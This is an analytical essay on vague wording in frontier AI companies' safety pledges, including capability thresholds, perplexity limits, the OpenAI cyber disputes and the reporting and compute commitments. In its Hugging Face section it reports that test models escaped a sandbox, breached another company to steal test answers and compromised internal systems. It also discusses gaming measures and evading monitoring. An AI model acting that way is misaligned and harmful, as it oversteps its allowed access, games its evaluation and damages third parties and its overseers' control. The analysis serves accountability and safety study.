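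The attribution clause is there because progress can speed up for other reasons. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. This near doubling coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, when AI could still do little research alone. METR's measure, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, accelerated by only 40 percent that year. The choice of index could therefore determine whether an assessor concludes that the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic's own version of the index relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the group.

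It is hardest to tell how much AI has sped up progress when computation and AI assistance rise together. Suppose a company's training normally grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and that computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold. One year, AI agents write most of the company's code, and computation and efficiency each grow 9-fold. Training then grows 81-fold, which would normally take two years, so the rate has doubled. Whether it is also double the rate without AI depends on what the assessor thinks would have happened without AI.

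| The same year without AI's help | Computation | Efficiency | Total growth | Actual rate compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 2 times as fast |
| The company buys the extra chips anyway | 9-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold | 1.3 times as fast |
| It buys them, and extra experiments improve its algorithms | 9-fold | 5-fold | 45-fold | 1.2 times as fast |

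Only the comparison with the old trend gives a doubling. Anthropic probably intends that comparison, because its attribution clause lists extra computation among the causes to set aside, and there would be little to set aside if the baseline already included it. But half of the extra growth still comes from the chips, and the assessor has to decide whether the other half makes the doubling "substantially attributable" to automation. Assessors working from the same records could disagree about automation's share. One who attributes part of the improvement in algorithms to the extra experiments, as in the last row, would put it at about 27 percent. Another might argue that the company bought the chips only because it had AI agents to use them, and put it near 100 percent.

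Better records would narrow the disagreement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they allocate their computation. It also gives Anthropic's own figures. The allocation figures could help an assessor separate the effect of extra chips from the effect of automation. The share of work done by AI is a weaker guide to acceleration, since a model that writes 90 percent of the code may speed up research only slightly if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

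### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which gives it a firmer baseline. But the attribution problem remains, because the model must be "causing" the improvement and OpenAI gives no guidance on how to establish that. The speed-up is also much larger than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal rate would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000, times in a year.

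*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that this threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, developers would make 30 months' worth of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before OpenAI had to act. The objection is strong because OpenAI promises to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, and a halt does more good before that progress than after it. Anthropic has the lower threshold but does not promise an automatic halt when a model crosses it.

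The critique is less convincing when it suggests that current measurements might be too uncertain to detect a fivefold acceleration. It cites an estimate of how quickly training algorithms improve that ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so an error that large could easily hide a doubling but would be less likely to hide a fivefold jump. Anthropic's lower number should give an earlier warning but is harder to verify.

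The critique also notes that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. It proposes that an independent body make the decision, and that OpenAI halt once a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take human experts two months. The critique describes the two-month figure as somewhat arbitrary, but an outsider could check the result if testers could assemble enough tasks of that length.

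OpenAI's High threshold gives an earlier warning. A model reaches it if its "impact" matches what OpenAI would gain by assigning a very capable mid-career engineer to assist each of its researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024. Like Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, it compares the model with a person. OpenAI could therefore test it by giving some researchers a human assistant and others the model, although OpenAI couldn't restore the researchers' 2024 tools and habits.

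OpenAI doesn't define "impact", but it seems to mean productivity, the reading that Anthropic rejected for its own threshold. Productivity is a reasonable choice for a first warning because it can rise well before overall progress doubles, and a company can measure it in a trial. OpenAI also requires only a modest response, which is stronger security controls to keep outsiders from stealing the model.

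### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that doesn't require separating AI's contribution from other causes. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity describes how uncertain those predictions are, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

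Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models on perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. They would agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure and quoted someone at METR saying it was better than tracking computation alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, which counting chips would not capture.

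Pachocki also published OpenAI's results for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. That is more than Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five, but it doesn't follow that either company has crossed its threshold. Equal drops in loss don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability, and the figures alone can't show whether AI assistance, more chips or better methods caused the acceleration.

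A perplexity limit would be easy to state as a number, but the number depends on the text the model has to predict. OpenAI used a fixed sample from its own code, which other companies can't use to test their models. Pachocki acknowledged this difficulty of comparing companies and three others listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026): perplexity has no direct link to tests of dangerous abilities, it leaves out progress made after the first stage of training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

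In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. A Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

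Kaplan also argued that a developer could, with almost no effort, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game the measure. They say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and would therefore do badly at predicting ordinary text. But they consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

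Kaplan's remaining worry was that limiting the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has had trouble defining the last of these in its own policy, but tracking overall capability would address much of the first two objections. A limit that applied once either loss or overall capability crossed a threshold could catch o3 as well as GPT-4.5. To avoid the limit, a developer that deliberately worsened its loss figure would also have to hide the model's ability on the other tests.

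## "Many", "all" and "in conjunction with": two disputes over OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI had to apply its cybersecurity thresholds to real models in 2026, and outsiders twice disputed what their wording required. In February, critics said the company had released a model at the High level without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for. In July, two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and critics said the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Both disputes were over a few words in one table of the framework.

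### A condition in the wrong column

Each row of the table gives a capability threshold, the associated risk, and the safeguards OpenAI will require. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) on only one condition, "large-scale internal deployment".

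The risk column does contain a further condition. OpenAI warns that a model able to get past its monitoring and its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which it runs untrusted software, could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. But the warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without a human directing it. A reader has to decide whether the opening phrase limits only the warning or also the safeguards in the next column.

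A separate table, on risks that OpenAI is still learning to measure, makes this harder. In the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area. Taken alone, that sentence covers every High model, however little autonomy it has. But it sits in the autonomy row, under the heading "Potential response", so it could apply only to models capable of long-range autonomy.

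The wording began to matter on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for a new programming model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations, and in one it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

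In a note in the same card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was "ambiguous" and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for internal use of every High cyber model. It had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that critics did not accept the explanation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards, breaking commitments that state law now made binding. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

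The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI lists what it will do in the safeguards column, and its drafters included conditions there when they wanted them, such as "large-scale". OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better than it fits the wording, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's control. But OpenAI announced that reading in the same document as the release that depended on it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt beforehand, and contract lawyers similarly read an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

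The choice of reading mattered because the two sides disagreed much less about the safeguards themselves. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of its programming models, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal use would require. If the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI's monitoring fell short by the company's own account.

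### Autonomy without a test

OpenAI's reading raises the factual question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test or cutoff for this ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was missing, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

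The system card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. OpenAI thought the model's steady progress through the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. Without a cutoff, nobody can say whether these results amount to long-range autonomy.

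OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule High out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The autonomy rule gives a company less reason to build a good test, because weak tests lead to fewer safeguards under that rule and more under the cybersecurity rule.

The definitions make the second approach harder to defend. A model can qualify as High by automating cyberattacks from end to end, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. Long-range autonomy may also involve longer sequences of actions and tricking people when necessary, but the two abilities overlap heavily. Since OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex can automate attacks from end to end, it is hard to see how proxies could rule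 out long-range autonomy.

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened one into OpenAI over the July break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Bonta also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, made when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The reported investigation concerns the break-in, so it may never settle how to read the row at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

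### The Hugging Face breach and the word "Critical"

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the July incident began during a cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then breached Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI later explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

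The framework gives two routes to Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets the exploit route if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and these exploits must cover "all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is a working way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A model meets the strategy route if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal.

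The exploit route contains most of the difficult words.

| Words | What an assessor has to decide | What the breach showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" | How many systems are enough | Break-ins at two organisations, OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| "Hardened" | How strong the defences must be | An escape from an environment that OpenAI had built to contain its models; outsiders can't easily rate Hugging Face's defences |
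| "Critical" | Whether the public must depend on the system, or only its owner | Access to an AI company's systems and a research network, but not to a power grid or a hospital |
| "All severity levels" | Whether the model must exploit the most serious kinds of flaw | Use of unknown flaws, whose severity was unclear in July |

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that "a plain reading" would put the models at Critical, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-days together. But he conceded that the wording left room for dispute, since "all severity levels" might require a deeper kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Calvin also thought the unreleased model seemed to meet the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said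 that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnston's doubt applies only to the exploit route. The strategy route doesn't mention severity, "many" or "critical", and a model needs to satisfy only one route. The models had the general goal of doing well on a test and worked out for themselves that they could reach it by attacking another company. Whether their strategy was "novel" is debatable, but in the table's risk column OpenAI gives the use of novel zero-days as an example of a novel operation. The case for Critical is therefore stronger on this route, although an assessor would still need to know how well defended the targets were and how much each of the two models had contributed.

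OpenAI's other documents also support the critics' reading. In the risk column for Critical, the company lists attacks on "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure" as possible causes of catastrophe, and the July models compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI relied on the risk column in February to narrow its duties, so it has little basis for objecting if critics use the same column to interpret "critical". In May it also published its Frontier Governance Framework, whose top cyber tier is worded almost exactly like the Critical threshold. One example OpenAI gives of that tier is "autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities", which fairly describes what happened in July.

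OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It later described a different model as the first it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not given that designation to the unreleased model from the breach. OpenAI did not say in any of these statements which words of the threshold the breach had failed to meet.

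The breach also reopened the February dispute. If OpenAI owed misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, models that had worked alone for days seemed to qualify, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI could reply that it requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and that a test is not a deployment. That reading is possible, but it would leave models without the safeguards while their developers were testing their most dangerous abilities. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the incident.

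### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Astra was not involved in the breach, but OpenAI applied the same threshold to it a few weeks later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. On 1 September, the company said that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

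OpenAI published more evidence for this designation than it had for its silence about the July models. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen those problems in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and found two zero-days while working on it. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

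That last result comes close to the access that Johnston thought "all severity levels" might require. The evidence for "many" is thinner, because the examples cover only a few products. OpenAI may have reasoned that a model able to beat such well-defended software could beat many others. It may also have counted computers instead of products, since one flaw in a popular browser can expose millions of machines. "Many systems" could mean either, and OpenAI did not say which count it used or which of the two routes Astra had met.

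OpenAI also put the threshold into plainer words.

| Original threshold | Restatement of 1 September |
|---|---|
| "Tool-augmented" | "With the right tools and access" |
| Exploits of "all severity levels" | Ways to exploit unknown flaws, of any severity |
| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | "Many well-protected systems" |
| "Without human intervention" | "Without a person guiding each step" |
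| The strategy route | Left out |

The new wording is easier to read, but also easier for a model to meet. A model can now qualify regardless of how severe the flaws are or whether the systems are critical, even if a person guided half of the steps. However, a model that devised a new kind of attack without any zero-days would meet the original threshold but not the restatement. Two days later, OpenAI changed the sentence again in its release notes to require the model to develop "new ways" to exploit the flaws.

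OpenAI printed the original conditions further down in the September announcement, so it probably meant the plainer version as a public summary, not an amendment. But it introduced that version with "meaning that", and a critic could fairly quote it as OpenAI's own interpretation. Under that interpretation, the doubt about severity disappears and the July breach looks more like Critical than it did under the original conditions, though it would still be unclear whether the breach satisfies "many".

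When the 2025 framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high". Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI had a model that met it. Companies that leave the details of a distant threshold for later may have less time than they expect.

On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders rarely see such a decision, but they can't learn much from it without knowing what the bar was and how far the model fell short.

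### Whether OpenAI halted

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements, and continued other work on the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

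OpenAI can argue that it promised to stop only until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, which may take much less time than building them. It listed stricter controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and it let work continue only where those controls were in place. The rule exists to prevent development under weak safeguards, and pausing work that lacked the stricter controls served that purpose. A complete stop could have delayed the tests that showed what Astra could do and the safety research that OpenAI said it was moving to the new environments first.

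OpenAI might add that it had no duty to halt until 1 September, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than "meets". But OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it did so with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The case against OpenAI starts from the ordinary meaning of "halt", which is to stop, whereas OpenAI said that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The promise also has no exception for work that meets new security rules. And if a company can specify its safeguards on the same day it finds that a model may be Critical, the halt can last no time at all, which a reader in 2025 would hardly have expected.

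The critics have the stronger case on the wording, but whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on when it had specified a Critical standard. It did not call the controls it listed on 7 August a Critical standard. By 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for research. On 1 September, it said safeguards for a model as capable as Astra must "robustly prevent" attackers from misusing it and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. If OpenAI had specified the standard on 7 August, the partial pause went further than the framework required. If it did so only on 1 September, more than three weeks of work on Astra, and the restart of the large run, broke the promise. A dated document headed "Critical standard" would have let outsiders determine which date was right.

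OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, requires less than its voluntary framework because it allows continued development and internal use of a model if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels". Critics who wanted to hold the company to a halt in development would therefore have to rely mainly on the voluntary framework.

### What the rewrite has to settle

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework it promised in August, and no new version was among the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November. It has published parts of its new approach elsewhere. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this official. In November, *Managing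 frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The research safeguards could help with the question the breach raised about tests, because they need not depend on whether a test counts as a deployment.

The February dispute came from ambiguity, and the drafters could end it by moving one condition into the safeguards column or deleting it. If they keep the condition, they will also need a way to measure long-range autonomy, which rewording cannot provide. They could set the length of task a model must complete alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and count an unclear result as meeting the condition.

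"Many" and "hardened" are vague. OpenAI could ask outside experts to choose ten widely used products, then test a model against fully updated versions and count it as Critical if it breaks into three of them. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but any assessor with the results could apply them. "All severity levels" and "critical" are ambiguous as well as vague. The wording "including the most severe" would remove most of the doubt about the first phrase, and a list of sectors or types of software would do the same for the second.

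"Halt" is the clearest of the disputed words, but OpenAI left the rules around it incomplete. In 2025 the framework set a Critical threshold without a Critical standard for safeguards, so the company had to write the standard while deciding how much work to stop. The new version could include that standard from the start and list the activities that must stop, with any exceptions for safety testing. To check compliance, outsiders would still need OpenAI's records of which training runs it stopped and when.

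## "Significant" models and "public" releases: pledges to publish and to spend

The disputes over High and Critical were about what OpenAI had to do for models that its framework covered. When a qualifier determines what a promise covers, as in "significant" models, a company can answer a complaint by saying the promise never applied.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the sixth, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A company therefore must report on a release only if it is new, significant, public and within scope. The document defines only scope, which covers models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and includes GPT-4 and Claude 2 among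 its examples of that frontier.

"Current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the baseline is fixed and almost every large model since then is in scope. If it means the day of release, only a model that beats everything else on the market is in scope, and a company that always came a close second would never have to publish a report. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own "current most advanced model". Under that wording, a rival's better model no longer exempts a company, but "current" is still ambiguous in the same way.

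The companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul on 21 May 2024 also made a similar promise to report on their models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, limits this promise to models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only matches the most advanced ones therefore counts. The table applies each wording to two releases from spring 2025.

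| What the new model is compared with | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The best models of July 2023 | In scope | In scope |
| The best models on the day of release | In scope, by Google's account of its test results | Out of scope, by OpenAI's account |
| The company's own best model on the day of release | In scope | Out of scope, by OpenAI's account |
| Seoul: the most advanced models | In scope | Probably out of scope |

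Neither document gives a deadline for the reports. The Seoul signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed a risk threshold, but they set no such requirement for their promise to publish.

### An "experimental" release

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought the model almost certainly fell within the scope of the White House commitments. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into production. But Google had given the model to hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier,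 TIME reported.

On 16 April Google released essentially the same model again, labelled a "preview", with a short model card. On 28 April it added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. Counting from the earlier release, the report was 22 days late if the short card is enough and 34 days late if it isn't. If the preview counts as the release, the report was on time.

The word "experimental" doesn't appear in either set of pledges. It describes a company's plans for a model. Anyone could use this one, so Google's explanation fails on the ordinary meaning of a public release. The label can also postpone a model card indefinitely. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed cards for models as old as Gemini 1.0 but had none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which according to a footnote came out "as an experimental model only".

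On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. They also wanted safety reports on a set timeline and the names of all outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model at issue. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

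PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, says the late report broke the "spirit" of a promise to assess risks before deployment. It also says Google "explicitly violated" a promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

The second charge is stronger. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the Seoul text requires companies to consider outside results only "as appropriate". But in April Google did not answer direct questions about government testing, and it didn't confirm the institute's role until August. Its best defence is that it promised a general account of its process, not a separate one for each model.

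### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and told reporters that the model was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) noted that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

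This is a fair reading of the Seoul wording and one of the two readings of the White House scope. It is also somewhat reasonable, because a model weaker than those a company has already assessed will usually add less risk. But OpenAI gave no test for "frontier", and a weaker model can still matter if it is fast and cheap enough for many more people to use. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improvements made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that each company could decide whether and when to publish one.

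OpenAI's list of system cards, *Deployment safety*, now includes addenda for smaller updates, such as an October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna. But a similar gap appeared on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card for Thinking only. Mahajan and a co-author criticised this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art), arguing that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work. For example, Pro scored 89.3 percent on a test of finding information online, against 85.9 and 84.0 percent for its main rivals.

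They soon added a correction saying that Pro was probably the same underlying model, with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. If so, OpenAI had released one model and published one card. Mahajan and the co-author replied that people use the whole system, which can do more than the model alone. OpenAI itself had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 for biological risk, because extra attempts can raise scores and the model was close to the High threshold. The Seoul commitments cover "models or systems", so they fit this case better than the White House promise to report on a "model".

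### Triggers with a named baseline or a date

A company can avoid arguments about the frontier by comparing each new model with its own earlier models instead of competitors'. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risks its models pose. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it has to publish an analysis of what has changed. Small improvements across several releases add up, because Anthropic compares each new model with the models in the report, not with the previous release. But "significantly" has no defined cutoff, and Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies.

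Some earlier triggers were numerical, but they set when companies should test a model, not when they should publish. METR found that safety frameworks typically call for testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's 2023 framework required new tests whenever effective computation, which adjusts for better methods, more than doubled. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework set the figure at fourfold, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for sixfold. If effective computation grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, models would reach those triggers about every 4, 8 and 10 months, respectively.

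Outsiders can't see a company's effective computation. They have a better chance of estimating the raw amount, which California's Senate Bill 53 uses to decide which models count as frontier models. But a trigger based on training would miss GPT-5.4 Pro if Pro is the same model making more attempts.

A deadline in days is the easiest to check. Under a 14-day limit, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been late, as would OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool it launched in February 2025 and documented 22 days later. Both would have met a 30-day limit, although Google's first model card contained little about safety. A deadline therefore also needs a list of what the report must contain, and a starting point that the company can't move by calling a release experimental.

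### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tested how far outsiders could check all eight White House commitments. They split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

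| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the companies never agreed to show the public what they had done, and some had good reason not to. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where too much openness could help thieves. The average there was 17 percent. (The study also gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

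High scores can mislead too. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. The researchers also judged each company mainly on its flagship model, so a company could score well on reporting and still release other models without a card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 a few months later.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, or 75.6 percent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but two people answering at random, each saying yes 53 percent of the time, would agree on 50.2 percent. The scorers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance, (75.6 − 50.2) ÷ (100 − 50.2) ≈ 0.51. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording. They found it especially hard to judge the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and protecting children. Meta earned the point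 for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

They mainly recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Companies could then publish a report after six months on what they had done for each commitment.

### Twenty percent of an unknown total

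In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge had a number, a starting date and a period, but outsiders couldn't check it because OpenAI kept the total, the timetable and the accounts private.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had explained to the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until a large final allocation. The table shows how much these readings differ for an imaginary company that had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubles it each year. Each percentage is a share of the company's capacity in that year.

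| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 units (20%) | 20 units (10%) | 20 units (5%) | 20 units (2.5%) |
| A fifth, spread evenly over four years | 5 units (5%) | 5 units (2.5%) | 5 units (1.3%) | 5 units (0.6%) |
| A fifth, mostly in the last year | 1 unit (1%) | 1 unit (0.5%) | 1 unit (0.3%) | 17 units (2.1%) |

Under the first reading, the team gets four times as much computing in total as under either of the others. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

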